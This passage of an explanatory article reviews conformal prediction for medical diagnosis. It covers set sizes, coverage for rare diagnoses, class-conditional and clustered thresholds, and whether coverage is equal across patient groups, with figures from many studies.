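LAC's coverage in the table is 80.5%, nearly ten points below the target. Octadion and colleagues treat this as a failure of the score, but LAC has the same guarantee as the other methods, and chance can't explain so large a shortfall if the calibration set holds thousands of exchangeable images. Either the calibration images differed from the test images or the code had a fault. A difference between the images is more likely, because Hirsch and Goldberger pooled the benchmark's validation and test images and split them at random, and all their APS and RAPS variants covered at least 89.9%. The RAPS lists in Octadion and colleagues' study kept their coverage up because they were never empty and so always included the top label.

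The two studies also report very different set sizes for the same benchmark and target. Boman warns that set sizes from different papers are usually not comparable unless the models are identical, because a better model shortens the lists under any score. A hospital choosing a score has to compare the options on its own model and patients.

With many labels, a long list can still be useful. *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* (Pontikos, Woof and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts from eye scans which of 63 genes causes a patient's inherited eye disease. If the system lists its five most likely genes for everyone, the list includes the right gene for 83.9% of patients. Its prediction sets averaged 8.1 genes and included the right one for 90.5% of patients.

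A list of eight genes still rules out 55, and identifying the gene is hard for people. Eight specialists, each allowed five guesses from 36 genes, found the right one in 29.5% of 50 cases from a single image. The part of Eye2Gene that reads that type of image found it in 76%. The list's coverage applies only to patients whose gene is among the 63, but researchers have linked 281 genes to these diseases.

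### Shortening the lists with better probabilities

In the nine-task comparison, changing the score changed the average list length by less than 0.2 labels, while improving the probabilities shortened it by about one. Bozorgtabar and colleagues' method adjusts the probabilities so that images that look alike get similar ones, and it also changes the score for images the model is likely to get wrong. At the 90% target, the method cut the average list from 3.99 to 3.07 labels with LAC and from 4.05 to 2.95 with APS. Most of the reduction came from adjusting the probabilities, which preserves exchangeability because it treats calibration images and new images alike and ignores their labels.

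If a hospital retrains the last layer of its model on the calibration cases and then uses the same cases to set the threshold, the lists get even shorter but lose the coverage guarantee. In this comparison, doing so reduced the LAC lists to 2.40 labels, but coverage fell to 84.2% because the model had already been trained on the calibration cases. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by adapting the model again for each new image, as full conformal prediction does. It reports lists up to 27% shorter with the same coverage guarantee, though the repeated fitting takes much more computation.

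Test-time augmentation requires no retraining. It makes several altered copies of an image, for example by cropping, shifting or rotating it, then runs the model on each copy and combines the outputs. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fifth of the labelled data to learn a weight for each kind of alteration and kept the rest for calibration, because using the same cases for both steps could break exchangeability. The sets became 10% smaller on average, and 14% smaller when the researchers degraded the test images. With RAPS on a 1,000-label collection, the average set shrank from 37.8 labels to 31.2 at 99% coverage, but only from 2.55 to 2.31 at 90% coverage.

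The gain came mostly from moving up true labels that had ranked far down the list. Only 3% of the sets that shrank belonged to images whose top label changed from wrong to right. More often, the true label rose from, say, 200th place to 100th. An ordinary classifier's top label would still be wrong, but a conformal method can then include the true label with fewer wrong ones above it.

MIT CSAIL's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings*, an announcement of this work, uses chest X-rays as its motivating example and cites reductions in list length of up to 30%. However, the experiments used photographs of everyday objects, wildlife and birds, and the reductions may be smaller in hospitals. The gains were small and inconsistent on the bird photographs, which had the fewest labelled images, at about 2,800. Many hospitals have only a few hundred for calibration. Some alterations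 to an image can also change the correct answer in medicine. For example, mirroring a CT slice can make a left kidney look like a right one. Learned weights can exclude a harmful alteration, but only if there are enough labelled cases to learn the weights.

### The rescue rate

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* uses the name "rescue rate" for the share of wrong top predictions whose set still holds the true label. It reports the rate for four tasks on breast and lung cancer samples, all at a 90% target:

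| Task | Accuracy | Coverage | Average set size | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, DNA loss | 59.6% | 90.2% | 1.99 | 75.7% |
| Breast cancer, subtype | 64.1% | 90.2% | 2.00 | 72.6% |
| Lung cancer, biopsy site | 45.6% | 93.1% | 2.55 | 87.3% |
| Lung cancer, tumour site | 44.4% | 91.5% | 2.51 | 84.8% |

The rescue rate is highest for the lung tasks, where the models are worst. As in the earlier example of a model that is right for 70 patients in 100, the rate follows from accuracy and coverage when the top label is always in the set:

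rescue rate = (coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy)

All four figures in the table fit this formula. At a fixed coverage, a less accurate model therefore gets a higher rate.

Set size shows how much better than chance a rescue rate is. The DNA-loss task has three possible labels, and its sets hold about one label besides the top choice. Picking that extra label at random from the other two would rescue about 49% of the errors. The subtype task has four labels, and a random extra label would rescue about 33%. Its actual rate of 72.6% is lower than the 75.7% for DNA loss, but it is much further above chance. (The chance figures assume that sets are no longer when the top label is wrong; in practice they probably are, which would raise both.)

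### When there are only two labels

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that prediction sets have little practical value in tasks with few labels. If the only labels are benign and malignant, a non-empty set contains either one label or both, and a set with both gives the doctor no new information. A method could reach 90% coverage by giving the correct single label in 80% of cases, the wrong one in 10% and both labels in 10%. It could also reach 90% coverage by giving the wrong single label in 10% of cases and both labels in the other 90%.

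They tested this on skin images with seven diagnoses, using APS and a model with 77.8% accuracy. When they replaced each diagnosis in a set with "benign" or "malignant", most sets were uninformative at high coverage because they contained both. The cancer tasks above show a similar problem with three labels. Only 24% of the DNA-loss sets were singletons, and the average set contained two of the three labels.

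The skin result is partly due to the order of the steps. The sets had to cover the exact diagnosis, which is harder than covering benign or malignant, so they were longer than the simpler question required. A clinic that needs only the simpler answer can add up the probabilities within each group first and then calibrate on two labels. For tasks that need the exact diagnosis, *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity* (2025) reports how many broader groups a set spans as well as how many labels it holds, which would show when a short set still mixes groups. But grouping first is risky, because a patient with a 20% probability of melanoma might then get the set {benign}, and the 90% coverage guarantee applies to patients overall, not to melanoma patients separately.

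The objection is also weaker when the model is accurate. Mehrtens and colleagues had a second model that detected tumours in tissue slides with 97.6% accuracy. At a 95% target, such a model needs no double sets on patients like those used for calibration. Double sets become unavoidable when the target exceeds the accuracy. With 80% accuracy and a 90% target, at least 10% of patients must get a double set, and usually many more do, because the model's confidence scores don't perfectly separate its wrong answers from its right ones. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of double sets, but a clinic can count them on past cases before it adopts the system.

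With two labels and LAC, the sets containing both labels go to patients whose predicted probability of malignancy lies in a band around one half, for example between 0.30 and 0.70. Conformal prediction determines the width of that band from counted errors instead of guesswork, which is useful if the clinic sends those patients to a second reader. But for a patient inside the band, the set only lists the two diagnoses the doctor was already choosing between. It doesn't show whether the model's probability was 0.35 or 0.65, whichever scoring method is used.

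## Does a rare but dangerous diagnosis stay on the list?

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, give the hypothetical example of a doctor whose software lists likely diagnoses from head CT scans. The lists contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, but the doctor finds that they only ever include common and fairly harmless conditions, such as {normal, concussion}, and never a haemorrhage inside the skull, which can be fatal. The standard guarantee permits this because the lists can miss every case of a sufficiently rare disease and still reach 90% coverage overall.

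### What the overall rate guarantees for one disease

A 90% target allows 100 misses among 1,000 patients. If 20 of the patients (2%) have a certain disease, the lists can miss all 20. If 228 have it, the lists can miss at most 100, so they must include the disease for at least 128 patients, or 56% of those who have it.

For the general rule, let π be the prevalence of the disease, *c* the coverage among patients who have it and *d* the coverage among everyone else. Overall coverage is the average of *c* and *d*, weighted by prevalence, and the guarantee puts it at 1 − α or more:

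πc + (1 − π)d ≥ 1 − α

The worst case for the disease is perfect coverage of everyone else, or *d* = 1. Solving for *c* then gives

c ≥ 1 − α/π

If the prevalence is no higher than α, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the guarantee can hold even if the prediction set leaves out the disease for every patient who has it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, derive this bound and show a case that comes close to it. They studied 123 lung cancer patients, of whom 28 (22.8%) died within two years, and used one threshold for both labels, death and survival. After they adjusted a model's probabilities to the local death rate, coverage was 91.0% overall but 61.0% among the patients who died. These coverage figures are averages over 200 random splits of one small group, so they may not carry over exactly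 to other hospitals.

A hospital could guarantee coverage for patients with a rare disease by raising the overall coverage target. To guarantee 90% coverage for a disease with 2% prevalence, it would need a target of 99.8% (α = 0.2%). That requires at least 499 calibration patients and usually makes every patient's list much longer.

### Why the misses fall on some diagnoses

Common diagnoses supply most of the calibration scores, so they largely determine a shared threshold. If two of a clinic's 99 calibration patients have melanoma, removing them barely moves the threshold, however badly the model does on them. Models also tend to give low probabilities to diagnoses that were rare in their training data, which pushes their scores above the threshold.

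Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern in their skin-lesion experiment, which used 500 calibration images. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for nevus and below it for the other six diagnoses, including melanoma. Coverage modestly above the target for a common diagnosis can offset coverage far below it for others. For example, if nevi made up two-thirds of the patients and had 98% coverage, the other diagnoses could average 74% and overall coverage would still be 90%.

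A common diagnosis can also have low coverage if it is hard to recognise. The 2023 study by Ding and colleagues includes a test on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs with 1,000 roughly equally common labels. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. A hospital therefore has to check coverage for every diagnosis that matters, including the common ones.

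### One threshold per diagnosis

Class-conditional calibration sets a separate threshold for each diagnosis. The clinic groups its calibration patients by their true diagnosis and applies the usual formula within each group. Melanoma, for example, goes on a new patient's list if its score is no higher than the melanoma threshold. This method is also called label-conditional or Mondrian conformal prediction, although "Mondrian" also includes calibration within other kinds of groups.

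The clinic tests each candidate diagnosis against that diagnosis's own threshold, so it doesn't need to know which one the new patient has. If the patient has melanoma, their melanoma score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores of the melanoma patients in the calibration set. The earlier ranking proof therefore applies to melanoma patients on their own, and to patients with any other diagnosis in the same way. Using separate thresholds also preserves coverage when prevalence changes, as long as each disease still presents in the same way.

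Suppose the skin clinic has 39 calibration patients with melanoma. At a 90% target, the melanoma threshold is the 36th smallest of their scores. If that score is 0.95, melanoma goes on the list whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.05. The patient with a melanoma probability of 0.14 now has melanoma on the list, whereas the shared threshold left it off.

The nevus threshold may move the other way. If it falls to 0.40, nevus needs a probability of at least 0.60 to be listed. The model gave the patient with the dark spot a probability of 0.55 for nevus and 0.30 for melanoma, so the list would include melanoma but not nevus. Nevus would still be on the list for 90% of the patients who have one, even though it looks odd to leave out the diagnosis with the highest probability here.

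Class-conditional coverage resembles the sensitivity of a screening test. It measures how often melanoma patients have melanoma on their list, but not how many of the patients with melanoma on their list have the disease. If 20 of 1,000 patients have melanoma, 90% coverage means that 18 of them have it on their list. If melanoma also appears on the lists of 30% of the other 980 patients, that adds 294 false alarms.

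*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of setting a separate threshold for each label. It used 15 datasets with two labels, one rarer than the other. Three are medical, covering mammography, thyroid disease and hospital readmission. At a 90% target, average coverage of the rarer label was 30.5% with a shared threshold and 92.2% with separate thresholds. APS, the running-total score, reached only 55.6% with a shared threshold, so changing the score did not solve the problem.

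The average set grew only from 1.04 labels to 1.36, but the share of cases without a single-label set, which would go to a person for review, rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. These figures imply that about 37% of all cases then got the uninformative set of both labels.

### How many cases each diagnosis needs

Each diagnosis needs enough calibration cases of its own for the usual formula to give a threshold. With *n* cases, it does so only if

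n ≥ (1 − α)/α

With fewer cases, the threshold is infinite and the diagnosis goes on every patient's list. The minimum rises steeply with the target, and a rare disease takes many patients to reach it:

| Coverage target | Minimum cases of the diagnosis | Patients needed, on average, at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 450 |
| 95% | 19 | 950 |
| 99% | 99 | 4,950 |

A hospital that collects just enough calibration patients to yield nine cases on average will find fewer than nine about half the time. Li and colleagues calculate that, at a prevalence of 22.8%, a hospital needs 55 patients to have a 90% chance of finding at least nine cases. At 2% prevalence, it needs about 650.

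The minimum number of calibration cases gives a finite threshold, but the threshold is unreliable, as with any small calibration set. With ten cases and a 90% target, there is an 11% chance that coverage for the diagnosis is below 80%. A hospital that calibrates 20 rare diagnoses on ten cases each should expect about two of them to have coverage below 80%, without knowing which ones.

In the lung cancer study, Li and colleagues calibrated on 31 patients at a time, of whom seven on average had died. About three-quarters of the splits had fewer than the minimum of nine deaths, so every list in those splits included "death". Among patients who died, the share whose list contained only "survival" fell from 39% with the shared threshold to 1.7%, but 95.6% of all patients then needed a clinician's review.

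Li and colleagues blame the high review rate on the shortage of deaths in the calibration data. That can't be the whole explanation, because with 61 calibration patients the threshold was almost always finite, and 85% of patients still needed review. Much of the rest is probably due to the model separating the two outcomes poorly.

### A test on spine scans

Class-conditional calibration works much better when every diagnosis has plenty of cases. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* (Cina, Monzon and colleagues, 2026) tested it on MRI scans of 340 patients at a Swiss hospital. SpineNet, an existing model, graded spinal canal narrowing at 1,689 disc levels as normal, mild, moderate or severe. Half the levels were used for calibration, including about 135 with the rarest grade.

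With an 85% coverage target and one threshold shared by all grades, the prediction sets for levels with moderate narrowing included the correct grade only 71% of the time using LAC, the plain probability score, and 69% using APS. Moderate narrowing had the largest shortfall even though normal was the rarest grade, at 16% of levels. SpineNet graded moderate narrowing correctly only 13% of the time. With a separate threshold for each grade, coverage met the target for all four grades.

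The class-conditional sets were also the shortest of the four methods tested, averaging 2.13 grades at the 85% target and 2.42 at 90%. This is surprising, since LAC gives the shortest sets for a given overall coverage when the model's probabilities are right. SpineNet's probabilities were far from right on these patients. It called 85% of the mild cases normal, and its accuracies for the four grades imply that it was right on only about a third of all levels. Separate thresholds for each grade can partly correct such a bias by making "normal" harder to include and "mild" easier. With a more accurate model, they might well lengthen the sets.

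Meeting the coverage target for each grade also does not ensure meeting it in each part of the spine. At the lowest disc, between the last lumbar vertebra and the sacrum, coverage was 77%, below the 85% target.

### Sharing cases among similar diagnoses

With hundreds of possible diagnoses, many will have too few cases to set their own threshold. Clustered conformal prediction, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023, pools diagnoses whose model scores have similar distributions. It uses part of the calibration data to summarise each diagnosis by several points in its score distribution, such as the median and the 90th percentile. A standard clustering algorithm then groups diagnoses with similar summaries, and the method uses the rest of the calibration data to set one threshold for each group.

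The target coverage then holds for each group as a whole. For a single diagnosis, coverage can fall short of the target by at most ε, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two diagnoses in the group. The diagnoses need not be medically related, because the bound depends only on their score distributions.

The study compared the three approaches at a 90% target on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which some families of species are much more common than others. The coverage gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between each label's coverage and 90%.

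| Photographs and method | Gap, 20 cases per label | Set size | Gap, 75 cases per label | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one threshold | 5.2 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, one per label | 5.4 | 23.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet, one per cluster | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| iNaturalist, one threshold | 7.0 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| iNaturalist, one per label | 7.8 | 364.0 | 4.8 | 55.3 |
| iNaturalist, one per cluster | 6.4 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

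(The numbers of cases are averages, so many of the iNaturalist labels had fewer.)

Clustering kept the sets short and usually made coverage more even, but it helps least with the rarest labels. A label with too few cases to summarise gets the shared threshold, so a very rare disease keeps the same threshold that covered it poorly before. Based on these tests, Ding and colleagues recommend clustering when labels average about 20 to 75 calibration cases, and separate thresholds when even the rarest label has about 100.

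### Methods for very rare labels

Later methods address long-tailed data, in which a few labels are common and many are rare. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) divides the model's probability for each label by the label's prevalence, then calibrates one threshold as usual. If nevus has a probability of 0.55 and a prevalence of 60%, its ratio is about 0.9. Melanoma with a probability of 0.10 and a prevalence of 2% has a ratio of 5, so it goes on the list before nevus. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule gives higher average coverage across labels for the same average set size. The method can also give extra weight to chosen labels, such as endangered plants or aggressive cancers.

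They tested it on photographs of 1,081 plant species at a 90% target:

| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold per species | 780 | 0 |
| Probability divided by prevalence | 2.57 | 180 |

Lengthening the lists by an average of one species more than halved the number of badly covered species, which is worth the extra length. But the method still guarantees only overall coverage, and 180 species remained badly covered. A patient whose disease was covered as badly as those species would not benefit from the improvement elsewhere.

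Their other method takes a weighted average of the shared threshold and each species' own, which is first set to 1, the highest possible score, for species with too few cases. With 99% of the weight on the species' own threshold, the average set shrank from 780 species to 7.6, because a threshold slightly below 1 is enough to drop the hundreds of species to which the model gives almost no probability. For a 90% target, the method guarantees only 80% overall coverage, although coverage in the tests stayed close to 90%.

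*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* proposes penalizing labels that rank low in the model's output, as RAPS does, but with a larger penalty for common labels. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, this reduced the average coverage gap from 19.0 points to 15.9, which is still large, with sets of similar size.

These results come from photographs of plants, animals and objects, and the medical evidence is thinner. Kaur and colleagues tested their trust-score method on clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions. The standard lists averaged 27 conditions at 90% coverage. Their method lengthened the lists to 30 and reduced the average coverage gap between conditions only from 7.7 points to 7.5, which is little more than noise. The method was not designed to even out coverage across diagnoses, and the result suggests that any evening out it produces as a by-product is not enough.

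### Should the scarce cases train the model instead?

Mehrtens and colleagues ask, but don't test, whether a hospital with enough labelled cases to set separate thresholds should instead use those cases to improve the classifier. Calibration can put melanoma on more lists, but it can't make the classifier better at distinguishing melanoma from a mole. Improving the classifier can do this, which shortens the lists at any coverage target.

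Whether extra cases of a rare disease are more useful for training or for calibration probably depends on how many the model has already trained on. If it trained on 2,000 melanomas, 40 more will change it very little, but those 40 are enough to set a usable melanoma threshold. If it trained on only 30, another 40 could improve it a great deal. In practice, training usually gets priority, and Ding, Fermanian and Salmon note that it takes most of the available examples of rare labels, leaving few or none for calibration.

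But a hospital that trains on every case cannot measure how often its lists miss the disease. It needs held-out cases for that even if it never uses conformal prediction, and more if it wants to test the threshold as well as set it. For a dangerous disease, it makes sense to reserve a few dozen cases before training begins. A hospital with fewer than nine cases cannot provide a 90% guarantee for that disease without listing it for everyone, so clinicians will have to remember to consider it themselves.

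## Do the sets serve every patient group equally?

A 90% average can hide differences between patient groups as well as between diagnoses. Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If the sets include the true diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients, overall coverage is 90.5% and the guarantee holds. As with a rare disease, the guarantee could hold even if the sets missed the true diagnosis for every patient in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients or less.

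Coverage falls short in a group when the true diagnosis tends to score worse there than among patients overall, for example because the model trained on few such patients. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, show this in US survey data on 15,656 people. They predicted how much medical care each person used, so their method returned a range of values instead of a list of diagnoses. With one threshold for everyone and a 90% target, coverage was 92.0% for non-white people and 87.1% for white people.

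### A threshold for each group

Romano and colleagues propose equalized coverage, which means reaching the target coverage separately in each group. The hospital computes each group's threshold from that group's calibration patients, and the usual coverage guarantee then holds within every group. It can also do this for age bins or diagnoses. The model can still train on patients from all groups.

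In the survey data, separate thresholds brought coverage to 90.4% for non-white people and 90.2% for white people. The ranges became 6% shorter for non-white people and 8% longer for white people. A different score, which adapts the width of the range to each person, gave nearly equal coverage with a single threshold (90.5% and 89.4%). Changing the score can remove much of a gap, but only separate thresholds guarantee equal coverage.

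Separate thresholds need enough calibration patients in every group. Suppose 20 of a clinic's 500 calibration patients have the darkest skin type. With a 90% target, there is an 18% chance that coverage in that group is below 85%. If the clinic also splits those 20 patients into four age bands, each band has about five. A 90% target requires at least nine calibration patients per group, so the lists for patients in these bands would contain every diagnosis.

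In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that setting a separate threshold for each group can reduce coverage for a small group. They forecast brain biomarkers and cognitive scores for 400 people in an Alzheimer's study, calibrating on about 73 people at a time. Coverage for non-white participants fell from 95.1% with one shared threshold to 81.5% with separate ones. For people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, it fell from 86.7% to 55.6%.

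Coverage fell because the researchers used the largest available score when a group had too few cases for the standard formula to give a finite band. With this method, a group with four calibration patients gets only 80% coverage. To fix this, they pooled scores from several rounds of training and never let a group's threshold fall below the shared one. This brought coverage back to 95.1% and 91.1%, but the bands for people with two copies of APOE4 were nearly 50% wider than with the shared threshold alone.

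The same study suggests that a hospital should not look only at demographic groups. With a single threshold, coverage averaged 6.1 percentage points below target in the groups at highest clinical risk, defined by genes or severity. The average shortfall was zero in the groups defined by sex, age, education and race, though coverage was about five points short for people aged 80 or over. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), however, reports low coverage for Black and Asian participants in forecasts of brain volume. Separate calibration corrected this by widening their bands. The two results may be compatible, because Zhong and colleagues put all non-white participants in one group.

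### Patients who belong to several groups

A 70-year-old with dark skin belongs to an age group and a skin-type group, and the two may have different thresholds. Giving each combination of groups its own threshold resolves the conflict, but six skin types and four age bands make 24 combinations, and also dividing patients by sex makes 48.

A cautious alternative is to compute one list for each group the patient belongs to and combine them. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes this approach, which Barber and colleagues proposed. The combined list contains the list for the patient's age group and the list for their skin type, so coverage reaches the target in both groups. But the combined lists can be much longer than necessary, and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) calls the approach "severely conservative".

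*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) instead builds each patient's threshold from parts:

threshold = base value + adjustment for age band + adjustment for skin type

Quantile regression, an optimization method, chooses all the parts together. For a 90% target, it applies a penalty of 0.9 for each unit by which a calibration patient's score exceeds their threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls below. The total penalty is lowest when about 90% of the scores lie below their thresholds. Because each group has its own adjustment, this is true within every group. The clinic estimates about ten adjustments instead of 24 thresholds.

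The guarantee still covers only the groups the clinic has named. Coverage can be 90% for older patients and 90% for dark-skinned patients, yet lower for older patients with dark skin. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* gives tighter coverage in small samples and needs fewer assumptions about the data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows overlapping groups that also depend on the diagnosis, such as melanoma patients with dark skin.

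None of these methods makes up for having too few patients. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested several group methods on health-survey data across 100 random splits. Coverage was near the 80% target on average but varied widely between subgroups, because many were too small. In large subgroups, coverage was as stable as with a single threshold.

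Coverage can also be equal between broad groups but uneven within them. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted people's occupations from short biographies, using separate thresholds for women and men. Within one occupation, coverage still differed between the sexes by 16.1 percentage points. Their method adjusts the scores within each occupation before calibrating by sex, which raises coverage for the worse-covered sex and lowers it slightly for the other. It cut the largest gap to 9.0 points and lengthened the average list by about 0.01 labels.

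### Two studies of skin images

Lu and colleagues tested separate thresholds on 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, in work published in 2022. The photographs carry a Fitzpatrick skin type, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The researchers trained an ordinary image classifier five times and averaged the results. With a 90% target, they measured how much coverage and set size differed between skin types:

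| Method | Coverage disparity | Set-size disparity |
|---|---|---|
| APS, one threshold | 2.6 points | 3.5 |
| APS, one per skin type | 2.4 points | 9.7 |
| RAPS, one threshold | 2.6 points | 3.6 |
| RAPS, one per skin type | 2.2 points | 9.1 |

The paper describes these figures as average differences between pairs of skin types, but its formula divides the sum over 15 pairs by six, the number of skin types, instead of by 15. If the code followed the formula, every figure is 2.5 times too large. With APS, the true average difference in set size would then be about 1.4 conditions with one threshold and 3.9 with separate thresholds. This would not affect the comparison between methods.

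Separate thresholds therefore nearly tripled the differences in list length but barely changed coverage, which was already almost equal. The remaining gap in coverage may be mostly noise, because only about 660 photographs show skin type 6. Even if all of them had been test images, chance would typically shift the measured coverage by about one percentage point.

Prediction sets were largest for skin types 1 and 6. Lu and colleagues suggest that type 6 had large sets because the data contain so few examples of it, and type 1 because malignant conditions are more common in that group (15.4% of images, against 9.6% for type 6). If so, a difference in set size can reflect either a weakness in the model or a real difference in the patients' diseases.

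The December 2025 study *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* started from a much stronger model, Google's Derm Foundation, a large network already trained on skin images. It tested two image collections separately. ISIC 2019 had 23,254 usable images of eight diagnoses, mostly from Caucasian patients, and the Asan Medical Centre collection had 12,209 images of 12 diagnoses from Asian patients. The classifier was right on 70.3% of the ISIC test images and 68.8% of the Asan ones.

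Overall coverage matched the 80% target in both collections, but most ISIC sets held one or two labels, while most Asan sets held several. The study also looked at the ISIC images by sex and by age (under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60), but it reports no coverage figure or average set size for any of these groups.

The study doesn't report coverage by group. The closest figure it gives is the share of patients with each diagnosis whose true diagnosis was among the two most probable labels in the set. This was 80% to 100% for both sexes and all three age bands in the ISIC data, and roughly 70% to 90% in the Asan data. The difference can't be attributed to ethnicity, because the collections came from different hospitals and have different diagnoses. When one classifier was trained on both collections, using only the six diagnoses they share, accuracy was 72.5% on ISIC and 65.4% on Asan. Without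 coverage by group, the study doesn't establish whether these sets were fair, although it presents conformal prediction as a general measure of fairness.

### Equal coverage or equal list length?

For a given model and score, a group's coverage can be raised only by lengthening its lists. If the model is weaker on one group, equal coverage gives that group longer lists, which may help the reader less. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether this happens.

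Six hundred people recruited online took part in three tasks, none of them medical: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming an occupation from a short biography, and naming the emotion in a voice recording. In each task, 50 people worked without help, and three other groups of 50 each saw prediction sets from a different method, all with a 90% coverage target. Everyone answered 50 questions after 20 practice ones and had to choose a single label for each.

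The researchers compared the odds of a correct answer with and without the sets. They divided the improvement for the group that gained most by the improvement for the group that gained least, so a ratio of 1 means every group benefited equally. They used age groups for the photographs and gender groups for the other two tasks.

| Task | Thresholds | Largest coverage gap | Largest set-size gap | Ratio of benefits |
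|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | One per group | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | One | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | One per group | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices | One | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | One per group | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal but the benefits less equal. For photographs of older people, when the sets used one threshold, the odds of a correct answer were 8% higher than without help. When the sets used separate thresholds, the odds were 9% lower than without help, though neither difference was statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving up equal coverage as the standard of fairness, and propose equalizing either the average set size or the share of singletons across groups.

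The experiment supports the warning better than the proposal. No arm tested sets built to be the same size in every group, so the evidence for equal size is a correlation across tasks and methods. The third method's result on the biographies goes against equal size. That method fixed the average set size over all items, and its sets for women and men differed in size by only 0.01 labels, yet the ratio of benefits was 1.34, as unequal as with separate thresholds. The ratios are noisy, especially for the photographs, where each is the largest among four age groups, some of which are small.

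*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five conformal methods and four tasks, with language models answering in place of people. Separate thresholds again made the benefits less equal, as they had with people, but the size of the effect differed. For the voice recordings, the most-helped group gained 28% more than the least-helped in the human data and 79% more with the language model. Across methods, benefits were more equal in every task when set sizes differed less between groups, but less equal when coverage differed less.

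Liu and colleagues advise against setting thresholds by demographic group. They favour clustering labels of similar difficulty, as Ding and colleagues do for rare diagnoses, and using one threshold per cluster for all patients. This is reasonable to try, but each trend line is based on five methods and one split of the data, and no clinicians took part.

### What equal coverage protects

Romano and colleagues anticipated the objection about unequal length. They argue that a longer range for one group shows that the model's predictions are less certain for that group, and that the hospital should respond by collecting more data, finding better measurements or improving the model. Equal set sizes would hide the weakness. In the skin clinic with 62% coverage for black patients, the lists could be equally short for everyone while 38 of every 100 black patients received a list that omitted their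 diagnosis.

Such a miss probably matters more in a clinic than in these experiments, where participants chose among everyday labels they could judge for themselves and a wrong answer had little consequence for them. A doctor who relies on a short list may never consider a disease that is not on it, whereas a long list can at least prompt another test. Equal coverage is therefore the better minimum requirement for a dangerous diagnosis, and a large difference in list length between groups is a reason to improve the model before using it.

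Average set size can also mislead when groups have different diseases. Gao and colleagues show that one group can have smaller sets overall but larger sets within a particular occupation, because more of its members belong to occupations that are easy to predict. They found 20 such contradictions in the biographies, and only two remained after they reweighted the data to make women and men more comparable. A hospital should compare set sizes among patients with similar conditions before it treats a difference as unfair.

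*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes a third standard, which requires equal coverage across groups for people with the same true outcome. In a skin clinic, melanoma patients with dark skin would have the same coverage as melanoma patients with light skin. This standard generally conflicts with equal overall coverage. Suppose coverage is 80% for melanoma and 95% for everything else in both groups. If melanoma accounts for 20% of one group and 5% of the other, their overall coverage is 92% and 94%. For a dangerous disease, this standard seems closest to what patients need, but it requires the most data because the clinic needs enough melanoma cases from patients of each skin type.

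### Is the patient's group known?

Separate thresholds work only if the software has the patient's group when it makes the list. Lu and colleagues assume it does, although some of their photographs have no recorded skin type. The ISIC collection records age and sex, but the Asan collection does not record either. Annotators guessed the age of each person in the photographs Cresswell and colleagues used, and marked about a fifth of the test images "unknown". If the recorded groups are wrong, the guarantee applies to them rather than to the groups the hospital meant to protect.

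Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, avoid group labels. Their method learns a few typical patterns of scores and describes each patient as a mixture of them. It then converts each candidate diagnosis's score to a percentile within that mixture and applies one threshold to the percentiles. They report smaller coverage gaps between subgroups, with sets of similar or shorter length than those of other methods. But the method guarantees coverage only on average across all patients, and coverage in a subgroup depends on how well the learned patterns fit that subgroup.

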